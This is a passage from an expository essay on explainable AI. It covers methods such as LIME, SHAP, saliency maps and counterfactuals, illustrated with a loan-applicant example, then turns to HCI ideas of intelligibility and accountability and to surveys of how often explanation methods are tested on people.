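# Explainable AI for the people who use it: making interactive systems intelligible and accountable

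## How explanation methods work and whom they were built for

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output, such as a diagnosis, a label on a photograph, a risk score or a recommendation. Programmers have worked on the problem since the 1970s. It became its own field in the late 2010s, as banks, hospitals and courts came to rely on statistical models whose workings people could not follow. Several of the most widely used methods date from 2013 to 2017, and their main users are the people who build models.

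An imaginary applicant for a bank loan earns £30,000 a year and owes £20,000. The bank runs these figures through a model that returns an approval score between 0 and 1, and lends to applicants who score 0.5 or above. She scores 0.1, so the bank turns her down. She would like to know why, as would the loan officer who has to tell her, and the engineer who maintains the model might too, but each would use the answer differently.

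### Trained models and black boxes

A model of this kind is a mathematical function that takes figures from the application and produces a score, using adjustable numbers called weights. To train the model, the bank's software runs thousands of past applications through the function, compares each score with whether the borrower repaid, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Nobody writes down a rule for granting loans, so whatever rule the model applies is contained in the weights.

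A neural network consists of layers of simple units connected by weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple curve to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the applicant got 0.1, because no single weight has to represent anything like "too much debt". Even small networks have this problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a toy network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from only three inputs. Networks that label photographs have millions of weights.

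This is why people use the term "black box". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. One example of a secret function is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Our applicant may well face both obstacles at once.

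### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One response is to replace the black box with an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow its computation directly. Examples include a table of points or a short list of if-then rules. Rudin describes a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm found the three rules in data, but a judge could check the result by hand.

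The alternative to an interpretable model is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure computes. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computed. This question doesn't arise for an interpretable model, which is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is usually a simpler approximation of the model. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model.

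The usual reason for using post-hoc methods is that people expect complicated models to predict more accurately. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires giving up interpretability, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and make larger gains. A loan file is a table of meaningful features, so the bank in our example could quite possibly do without a black box. The argument is weaker for language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but grant in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that large language models have no known interpretable form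 and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Many post-hoc methods are feature attributions: they give each input feature a number for its share in the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks nearly straight if one examines a small enough piece of it. For the loan applicant the procedure would run like this:

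1. Generate several thousand variants of her application by changing some of the figures at random. (For a text, LIME deletes words. For a photograph, it greys out patches.)
2. Run every variant through the bank's model and record the scores.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to her real application, so that remote ones hardly count.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results, allowing it only a handful of features.

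The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. They might show that debt lowers her score sharply and income lowers it less. The linear model is a local surrogate, meaning that it approximates the bank's model only for inputs close to hers. Another applicant would get a different surrogate. LIME searches for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g reproduces the bank's model f on the variants, πₓ is the closeness weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

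LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals, so it works on any model that someone can query, but it takes computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. Someone also has to decide how wide the neighbourhood is and how many features to keep.

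### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a starting value plus one number per feature. They proved that only one way of choosing the numbers meets three conditions. The starting value and the numbers must add up to the model's output. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes the same or more, whichever other features are present, its number must not go down. The numbers that meet these conditions are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. The method is called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

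To use it, one has to say what the model's score would be if a feature were unknown. SHAP takes the average score over the values that the unknown feature might have. Suppose that with nothing known about an applicant, the average approval score is 0.5. With only our applicant's income known, the average is 0.4. With only her debt known, it is 0.3. With both known it is 0.1, her actual score. Together, then, the two features cost her 0.4. How much of that belongs to income depends on which feature comes first, so SHAP goes through every order and takes the average:

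| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Income gets −0.15 and debt gets −0.25, which add up to the full drop of 0.4.

For M features, the general formula is φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]. The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature i, and f(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each added feature. With twenty features, there are more than half a million sets for each feature's value, so for most models the software estimates the values from a sample.

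The −0.25 for debt is a comparison with the average applicant. It does not show what would happen if she paid off some of the debt.

### Saliency maps: which pixels move the score

A photograph has far too many pixels for this sort of calculation, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used derivatives instead. Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "dog". The derivative for each pixel is the rate at which that score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The software computes these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, as it does in training. In training, the pass gives derivatives for the weights, which the software then adjusts. Here the weights stay fixed and the pass continues down to the pixels. The software drops the plus and minus signs, keeps the largest value among each pixel's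 three colour channels, and draws the result as an image called a saliency map. The bright areas are those where a tiny change would move the "dog" score most.

Unlike LIME, this calculation requires access to the network's internals, but it is very fast. If the bank's model is a neural network, the same calculation gives the slope of the score with respect to income and debt at our applicant's figures. For an image, the map shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not what the network does with them.

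### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have produced a different output. Wachter and colleagues proposed this method for people like the loan applicant, partly to help them contest decisions under European data protection law. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan because her income is £30,000, and the bank would have made the loan if it had been £45,000.

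Training adjusts a model's weights to fit fixed data, whereas the counterfactual search for such a statement keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data. It starts from her application, x, and looks for the nearest altered application, x′, that reaches the score she needs, y′. It does this by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises the gap between the new score and the target, and the second is the distance between the two applications. The software raises λ step by step until the gap is small enough.

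The result depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ on it. Suppose this is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. Raising her income by £15,000 is then a distance of 1.5. If cutting her debt by £12,000 would also bring her score to 0.5, that is a distance of 3, so the search reports the income change. SHAP gave the larger share to debt because it divides up the difference between her score and the average applicant's, whereas the counterfactual search finds the smallest change that would bring her score to the threshold. She may find it easier to pay off a debt than to raise her salary by half, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals.

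### What developers do with the results

Developers mostly use these outputs to find out what is wrong with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages from outside the newsgroups, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

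The same paper contains the field's best-known demonstration. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the model and twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The increase in students who noticed the snow is large, but some of the change may come from a second look at the pictures, because the same students answered both times and there was no comparison group.

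Inspecting a model can also reveal errors in its data. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, retell the case of a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying and had learned that a history of asthma lowers it. Physicians expect asthma to raise the risk, but asthma patients typically got prompt and aggressive treatment, which is probably why fewer of them died. The model was accurate on test data, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. But the model was inherently interpretable because it added up separate curves for single features and pairs of features. People could therefore see the asthma term, and a domain expert could set it to zero.

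A developer can treat an explanation used like this as a hint and check it by removing the suspect feature and retraining, or by running a thousand other cases. A misleading hint wastes some time. Wachter and colleagues had to do some of this checking when they ran their search on the law-school network. One of the first results for a Black student included a race of −0.4, although race in the dataset could only be 0 or 1. When they restricted the variable to those two values and searched again, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which was evidence that the predicted grade depended on race. A student who received only the first result could not have used it.

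People without technical training can do such work too if somebody gives them a way to change the model. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers who knew nothing about machine learning to mark words the atheism classifier should ignore, and retrained it without those words after each round. Three rounds took a little under eleven minutes of a worker's time in total, and the classifier then did considerably better on the outside web pages. Our loan applicant, by contrast, has only their own file and a refusal, and cannot rerun the model.

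### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

The first systems that explained their conclusions used rules written by people. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, had a rule that if an organism stains gram-negative and is spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Such expert systems could show the rules behind a conclusion. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), these explanations were often hard to follow even for developers and largely unintelligible to end users, because human experts did not recognise the reasoning as their own. Expert systems also proved expensive to build and brittle in practice, and they were overtaken by models that learn from data, which have no such rules to show. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals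 to address this problem. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), cited LIME as one promising direction. The programme began in May 2017, and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation.

DARPA explicitly intended these methods for an end user who depends on the system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) added that this user would be an expert in the subject but not in machine learning.

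For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. They found that explanations of single predictions went mostly to machine-learning engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values. Exceptions included a lender that gave attributions to its loan officers, but in the one counterfactual project they list, a healthcare model, the explanations also went to engineers. Many of the organisations belonged to a single industry and non-profit partnership, so the sample does not represent all users of AI.

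Moshkovitz and colleagues found a similar pattern more recently. Of 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, 70.6% had used feature attribution, 52.9% wanted to debug a model, and 44.1% had trouble explaining the results to end users. They also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a study with users.

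## What "intelligible" and "accountable" mean

Researchers in human-computer interaction were working on the user's side of this problem well before LIME or SHAP. In 2001, Bellotti and Edwards defined the two terms in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, and later researchers adopted them, sometimes with different meanings. They were writing about context-aware systems, which use sensors to work out where people are and what they are doing, then act without waiting for a command. Such a system might forward someone's phone calls as they walk from office to office, or share notes among people in the same meeting.

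### What sensors miss

Bellotti and Edwards begin with a person dictating a document in a context-aware building when someone elsewhere in the building tries to call them. Whether the system should connect the call depends on who is calling, what mood the person is in, what they are wearing, and whether the document is a resignation letter. Sensors cannot reliably detect most of this. People also improvise, so designers cannot work out the right action for every situation in advance. The system cannot rely on people to report their own state either, because earlier studies found that they forget to update even simple settings. Bellotti and Edwards conclude that the system has to leave such decisions to the person, who can decide well only if they can see what the system has inferred and what it is about to do.

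Their everyday example is a thermostat. It measures temperature, but it cannot determine whether a room is too hot, because that depends on who is in the room and whether they have just been for a run. Two people who share a house may disagree about it. So the device has a dial that anyone can turn and a display that shows its target temperature. If the display shows a reasonable setting and the room is still sweltering, the occupant can work out that the air conditioning is broken. If the thermostat were hidden or its display blank, the equipment would work just as well technically, but the occupant could not adjust it properly or notice the fault.

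This essay argues from examples, and part of it is dated because software can now infer far more from speech and text than it could in 2001. But when two people want different temperatures, better sensing does not settle whose preference should win. Better inference can also make a device harder to follow. Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the future*, cite a study of the Nest thermostat, which predicts when people will be at home and sets the temperature itself. The study found that users often had difficulty understanding what it did.

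### Two definitions and four principles

Bellotti and Edwards call a system intelligible if it can show its users what data it holds, which sensors or inferences the data came from, and what action it is taking. They use "accountability" to mean that users are answerable to one another, which a system must enforce when it acts on guesses about a social situation in ways that affect other people.

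They derive four design principles from the two definitions:

1. **Inform users of what the system can do and how it currently reads the situation.** If a conference system shares notes automatically, people may want to know whether it links devices by infrared, which needs a line of sight, or by radio, which only needs them to be near.
2. **Give feedback before and after an action.** Users should be able to find out what will happen if they do something, and then what they have done. A system called PEPYS at a Xerox laboratory recorded people's movements and inferred their activities, often wrongly, with no feedback at all. One of the two authors discovered that it had been tracking her before she volunteered to use it.
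3. **Disclose who is acting and what they are doing.** A system at Apple played a sound whenever someone opened a public folder on a user's hard drive. Some users were disturbed to hear how often strangers looked through folders that they had chosen to share.
4. **Give users control, and defer to them, especially where interests conflict.**

Designers may drop a principle, but Bellotti and Edwards want them to rule it out explicitly rather than never consider it.

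In their fourth principle, Bellotti and Edwards match the form of control to how much doubt there is about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system can act, as long as the user can easily correct it. If the doubt is significant, the system should propose an action and let the user confirm it. If there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. AutoCorrect in Microsoft Word acts first and leaves the user to correct it, even when it should ask, and Bellotti and Edwards report that most people they know often find this infuriating.

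The scheme needs a decent estimate of the system's uncertainty but includes no method for getting one. If the system is confident but wrong, it will go ahead, and the user has to notice the mistake without a prompt. The scheme also does not account for how much damage a mistake would do. A misplaced capital letter and a refused loan call for different treatment, even if the system is equally sure of both.

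Bellotti and Edwards were replying to Dey, Salber and Abowd, who proposed building context-aware systems from separate components, with one interpreting the sensor data and another acting on the result. They objected that the acting component has no access to the reasoning behind its actions and so cannot show it to users. A bank that buys its credit scores from another company has the same problem. If the loan officer's screen receives only the figure 0.1, it cannot explain the score, however well it is designed.

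### Who answers to whom

"Accountable" has at least three meanings in this literature, which people often conflate. Bellotti and Edwards mean accountability between users. Computers let people act on one another without being seen, which makes it easier to behave badly, so they propose making the actor visible. They compare this to caller ID, which telephone companies introduced to address similar problems. At the bank, a log that shows our applicant which employee opened her file would serve the same purpose.

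Another meaning comes from sociology. Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), argued that people understand each other more by noticing and repairing misunderstandings as they go than by reading intentions correctly. For example, a lecturer who sees frowns goes over the point again. Suchman studied a help system on a large Xerox photocopier that had almost no way to notice or repair misunderstandings. Users entered what they wanted to copy, and the system treated their actions as steps in its plan for the job, displaying the next instruction whenever it detected an action, such as closing a cover. It could not detect most of what users did. If someone misread one instruction and then closed the right cover, the next instruction appeared as usual, suggesting to the user that everything so far had been correct.

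People are also good at finding sense where there is none. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked someone they believed was a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found consistent advice in them. When two answers contradicted each other, they assumed that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. A user who says a system makes sense may likewise have supplied the sense themselves, so asking users whether they understand a system is a poor test of its intelligibility.

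Dourish (1995), in *Accounting for System Behaviour*, turned this line of thought into a proposal for software. Suppose someone asks a copier for six double-sided copies of a 20-page document, and it runs out of paper halfway through. The display software may be unable to tell whether the copier has finished three complete copies or half of all six, because programmers normally hide the inner steps of one component from the others. Dourish wanted each component to carry an "account", a description of its own behaviour that it keeps up to date as it runs. The causal connection runs in both directions, so a user who edits the account also changes what the machine does.

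Such an account can leave things out. A copier that handles several pages at once may have an account that shows it handling one at a time, as long as it can enter a state that matches the account whenever a user could step in. Dourish calls this accurate but not precise. He contrasts it with displays that infer what a program is doing from outside signs, such as disk activity, and can stop matching the program's behavior. LIME is closer to that kind of inference, and editing its linear surrogate does not change the model.

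Button and Dourish (1996), in *Technomethodology*, called this property computational accountability. They took the word from ethnomethodology, Garfinkel's branch of sociology. There, an action is accountable if people perform it in a way that lets others recognise what it is, and the term does not imply blame or redress.

Nilsson and colleagues showed 32 people, in two focus groups, cheerful and disastrous versions of life in an automated home. Participants wanted clear explanations of why the house did things, but not in great detail. One said that everyone lives in a house they don't understand, unless they know how a gas boiler works, and another replied that people do understand the thermostat, because it is simple. But an explanation did not make behaviour acceptable. Several people objected to windows that open by themselves when nobody is home, however good the reason. Others asked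 whose interests the system served, for instance if it ordered a spare part that suited the washing machine's manufacturer better than the owner. The participants were university staff and visitors to a technology festival talking about imaginary homes, so the study shows which concerns come up but not how common they are.

The worry about the manufacturer concerns an organisation, which leads to the everyday meaning of "accountable". Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, find that definitions of accountability share the idea of answerability, the need to explain or give an account. They argue that transparency and explainability have little effect unless someone can hold an entity to them. Scholars of government often call the person or body that asks for the account a "forum". It could be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman,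 and statutes and court rulings determine much of what it may demand.

| Meaning | Who or what gives the account | Who receives it | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability between users | A user | Other users | The applicant can see who opened her file |
| Computational accountability | The software | The person using it | The loan officer can see that the model used last year's debt figure |
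| Accountability in the everyday sense | An organisation | A forum that can impose consequences | The bank must defend the refusal to an ombudsman, who can overturn it |

Each can exist without the others. Bellotti and Edwards themselves sometimes call the system accountable, although their definition covers only its users.

### Transparent, interpretable, explainable, intelligible

The neighbouring words are no tidier. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, worked through 222 papers and collected the questions that each kind of research assumes users have. They sorted these by the user's mindset, by how the user gets the knowledge, and by what the knowledge is about. A user may have a practical goal, may want to make sense of an experience, or may want to criticise the system on ethical or legal grounds. The knowledge can concern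 one output, the general process, how to operate the system, or matters beyond its use such as how a company developed it. Five of their eight terms matter most here:

| Term | Typical question | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Why did it do this and not that? What if conditions changed? | By actively querying the system |
| Transparency | How does it produce an output? How did people develop it? | The system presents information |
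| Interpretability | Is it sensible, or arbitrary? | From information about its inner workings, sometimes at expert level |
| Explainability | Should I trust this prediction? | The system presents information about outputs and processes |
| Accountability | How fair are its decisions? | From the system or from third parties such as journalists, and by challenging it |

Eiband and colleagues describe how researchers use "intelligible" and "accountable", including where the meanings overlap, without trying to redefine the words. This usage sometimes differs from that of Bellotti and Edwards, whose thermostat is intelligible because it always displays its setting. In most of the later work, users have to ask for such information.

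These terms describe different things. Transparency depends on whether an organisation publishes information. Interpretability depends on the form of the model, as with Rudin's list of three rules for predicting re-arrest. Explainability is the ability to produce an explanation for an output, which a post-hoc method can provide even for a black box. Intelligibility depends on the user as well as the system, so a screen that a loan officer understands may baffle an applicant. If a court's software used Rudin's three rules but displayed only "high risk", the model would be interpretable but the system would be unintelligible to the defendant.

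### Hard cases

Suppose our applicant's bank publishes the source code of its lending model. The bank has been transparent, but she cannot read code. If the model is a neural network, even an engineer would learn little from the code without the weights. Publishing the weights too would let outside experts run and test the model, which could be very useful to a regulator. Neither disclosing code nor allowing an expert audit obliges the bank to answer the applicant, though Eiband and colleagues note that some writers on accountability have the first in mind and others the second.

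Suppose that the bank replaces the network with a short table of points, and a machine in the branch shows her every line. She sees that it has used a debt of £20,000, most of which she paid off last month. The machine has no button for corrections, and nobody at the bank deals with complaints. The system fully meets Bellotti and Edwards's definition of intelligibility but fails their fourth principle, because she has no control over it.

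The opposite arrangement is a black box run by a bank that must justify every decision to an ombudsman and correct every error. Many people would rather deal with this bank than with the helpful machine. The bank is accountable in the everyday sense, but it can justify its decisions only in a limited way. It can report how well the model did in tests, or have a loan officer judge the application afresh, but it can't explain why the model gave her 0.1. It will also have trouble finding some of its errors. When a borrower defaults, the bank learns that it was wrong to lend, but an applicant who was wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's records don't show the mistake. Unless the bank audits its refusals, it will correct only the wrongful ones that somebody else notices.

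### Does accountability require intelligibility?

People often argue that an organisation cannot be accountable for a system that nobody understands. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An organisation is accountable for a decision only if someone can require it to give an account of that decision.
2. An account of a decision has to state the reasons for it.
3. When a model makes the decision, the reasons are whatever the model computed from the person's data.
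4. Nobody can state those reasons unless the model is intelligible to them.

So an organisation that relies on an unintelligible model cannot be accountable for its decisions.

Williams and colleagues' idea of answerability supports the first premise. An obvious objection to the second and third is that institutions regularly answer for experts whose reasoning is opaque. A radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to say how, and no tribunal requires a record of her brain activity. If she is wrong, the hospital answers with her qualifications, her past results, the procedures she followed and, where necessary, compensation. Experts' accounts of their own work are also incomplete. Suchman cites research in which people who had followed instructions later left out most of what they did and kept the parts that matched the instructions. It seems unfair to demand a complete account from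 a machine when we accept an incomplete one from a person.

The reply is that only the workings of the radiologist's brain are opaque. A colleague can still ask her which part of the scan worried her, whether she had seen last year's, and what she would have concluded if the patient were thirty. She can also notice that the colleague has misunderstood her and try again. Suchman found that the photocopier lacked these means of repair. The hospital's account of the radiologist rests partly on such conversations, which a model that gives only a score of 0.1 doesn't allow. A model's blind spot also affects everyone whose data go through it, not just one radiologist's patients.

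One advantage models have over people here is that an investigator can run the same model on altered cases. Wachter and colleagues did this and found that a model's output depended on race. Such a finding gives a forum reason to question a decision, even if no one can understand how the model's weights produced it.

The argument therefore does not fully support its conclusion. An organisation can compensate people, reverse decisions and answer for its choice of model without anyone understanding how the model works. But to answer for the reasons behind a particular refusal, it needs a system intelligible enough for the question at hand, which may mean showing no more than a thermostat does. The person affected also needs some explanation, because most forums act on complaints. If the bank's letter gives our applicant no reasons, she cannot tell a sound decision from one based on a debt she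 has already paid off, and she has little reason to complain.

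## The research agenda set by human-computer interaction

The studies of thermostats and photocopiers come from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them, while LIME and SHAP come from machine learning. In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) mapped the citations among papers on explanation to measure how closely the two fields were connected. They then used the map to propose what HCI researchers should work on next.

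### How they built the map

The team began with a core set of papers about explanation. They picked 104 from their own knowledge of the field and found another 261 by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, for keywords such as "intelligible", "black box" and "counterfactuals". Some papers used the keywords in unrelated senses. In networking, for example, "transparency" can mean hiding a resource's location from users. Removing these papers left 289. The team also revisited the set whenever a topic they expected, such as the psychology of explanation, was missing. They then used Google Scholar to collect the 12,412 papers that cite at least one of the 289.

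The team looked for research communities using software that draws each paper as a dot and places two core papers closer together when many later papers cite both. For example, if papers that cite Bellotti and Edwards also tend to cite a certain paper on recommender systems, the two appear close together. The team marked off 28 clusters by eye and grouped them into nine communities, including early AI, context-aware systems, interpretable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and the psychology of explanation. They checked the clusters with an algorithm that split the network into groups with many links inside and few between them. It found 33 clusters, and the five extra ones were subdivisions of the clusters the team had marked.

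Citations don't show what connects two papers, so the team used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. A topic in which "patient", "diagnosis" and "clinical" all have high probabilities is presumably about medicine, but the software doesn't name topics, so the researchers read the top thirty words for each one and agreed on a label. They modelled 6,597 abstracts of citing papers and, separately, 10,891 paragraphs in which those papers mention a core paper, because the paragraph is more likely than the abstract to show why the author cited it. They could not use the remaining papers, which were not freely available or not in English.

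### Two fields with little contact

Research on context-aware systems, recommender systems and other software for ordinary users formed the largest and most central part of the map. Ideas moved easily between these groups. For instance, letting people ask a program "why" questions began in tools for programmers and became common in intelligent agents and context-aware systems. Researchers in this area also strongly emphasized testing with real users.

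Interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness were developing mostly on their own. Researchers in these areas worked on higher-stakes applications, such as medicine, finance and the courts, but they tested their methods mainly on standard datasets. They also drew little on what cognitive psychologists know about how people interpret explanations.

The clusters of older HCI work on interaction design were also far from cognitive psychology. Abdul and colleagues find this curious, because HCI researchers regularly borrow from other fields. They suggest that HCI researchers may have gaps in their knowledge, or that the psychological theories may be hard to apply. The two fields therefore differ clearly in user testing but much less in their use of psychology.

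Some of the distance on the map may reflect timing, since a paper from 2016 had had little time to collect citations from other fields. The finding about testing rests on topic labels and the team's reading of sample papers. The team did not count how many papers involved users, and there were exceptions, such as Ribeiro and colleagues, who had tried LIME on graduate students and crowd workers.

### Four directions

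Abdul and colleagues drew a four-part agenda from the map. One part is to recover methods from earlier rule-based systems. The first methods for explaining classifiers, from the mid-2000s, still had links to the literature on expert systems like MYCIN, but the newer work on interpretable machine learning had few. This may be because the old methods are obsolete, the new problems are different, or researchers neglected the earlier work. The map cannot show which, so they recommend re-examining the old methods. Their example is rule extraction, a method from the 1990s for turning a trained neural network into readable rules, which a few researchers had recently applied to deep networks.

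Abdul and colleagues also describe a shift from individual trust to society-wide accountability. Researchers on context-aware systems and interpretable models mostly try to earn the individual user's trust, whereas researchers on fairness ask how a system treats everyone it affects. Our loan applicant might understand her score perfectly and still want to know whether the bank refuses people like her more often than others, which she can't learn from an explanation of her own case. Abdul and colleagues conclude that HCI researchers need social science here, in addition to usability testing and cognitive psychology.

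Abdul and colleagues criticise both HCI and machine-learning research on explanations, and argue that each field should borrow from the other to make explanations both rigorous and usable. HCI researchers had shown that explanations can help users, but with simple, classical models. Real data have gaps and many variables, and often need more complicated models. Machine-learning researchers had such models but rarely put their explanations into interactive applications with real users. Abdul and colleagues add that the cause of a system's failure may lie outside the system. If a room is sweltering because the air conditioning is broken, the occupant needs to know that, but even a perfect account of the thermostat's calculations would not include it.

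The last part of the agenda is to replace static explanations with interactive ones. Most explanations from machine learning are a single picture or list, on the assumption that there is one message to convey. Abdul and colleagues would rather let people explore how a system behaves. Data scientists already had some tools for this, but the public had few. For example, one display of uncertain bus arrival times was designed for non-experts, but they could not interact with it.

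### Weaknesses of the map

Abdul and colleagues admit that choosing core papers by hand may have introduced bias. They suggest following citations forwards and backwards from the core set to find papers they missed. They had not yet analysed some fields that study explanation, including parts of philosophy and social science. They dropped less frequent topics, including smart thermostats, to keep their diagrams readable. They also assumed that a paragraph citing a paper is about that paper, although authors often cite carelessly.

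The team included work on how people learn complicated software because they expected it to be relevant, but the map put it far from the centre. It is reassuring that their expectations evidently did not determine the whole layout, although the map could still be missing relevant papers they never thought to include. The recommendation that HCI researchers take the lead is easier to discount, because it comes from HCI researchers writing for an HCI conference.

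### Human-centred explainable AI

Two years later, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) named the agenda in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. Their approach starts from who the user is and considers the values, relationships and institutions around the system as well as the algorithm. They recommend methods such as participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to design it. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe how such work in practice bases the choice of technique on users' needs, uncovers pitfalls in existing techniques, and supplies concepts for designing better ones.

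The movement meets mainly at an annual workshop at CHI, a leading HCI conference. The first three workshops, from 2021 to 2023, drew more than 350 participants in total. The organisers began with how to evaluate explanations, then turned to the harm explanations can do, for instance when a company uses them to win more trust than its system deserves. In 2024 they asked whether "opening the black box" was still a realistic goal for language models with hundreds of billions of weights.

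The sixth workshop, on the CHI 2026 programme, was about AI agents, which plan several steps, use other software and take actions with real consequences. Before an agent starts, a user may need to know what chain of actions a request could set off and what could go wrong. The organisers concede in their summary, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, that this is difficult even with their own expanded frameworks.

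Researchers have kept proposing frameworks. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask designers to settle who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions, and match six families of methods to these groups. They match only counterfactuals to operators or subjects. The other five, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, go to developers, validators or both. These matches are the researchers' judgement, and they illustrate their design process with an imagined case. Still, it is striking that, seven years after Abdul and colleagues, a framework written for practitioners includes so few methods for our loan applicant or her loan officer.

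### How much research tests explanations on people

User testing is the easiest part of the agenda to check. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months designing a Scopus search with a professional librarian, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts used terms for explainable AI. A narrower search for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" left 253. Three people scored each of these, and they removed 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 (54%) tested an explanation method on people, which is 0.7% of all 18,254.

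The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The narrower search, as printed, looks for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" and "participants" are not on the list, so the phrase "a user study with forty participants" would not match. The authors never read the 18,001 papers that the search excluded. They also did not separate papers that propose an explanation method from those that use one to make a scientific discovery, though they accept that the second kind probably doesn't need broad user testing. They reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

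Other counts use smaller samples, and all but one give higher figures. Suh and colleagues cite counts from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's scan of a 2017 workshop, a 2021 review by Wells and Bednarz, and a 2023 review by Nauta and others. The language-model survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives another. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) covers research on the interfaces that show people explanations.

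| Count | Papers examined | Share testing on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from an XAI workshop | None |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on explaining reinforcement learning | About a third |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | One in five |
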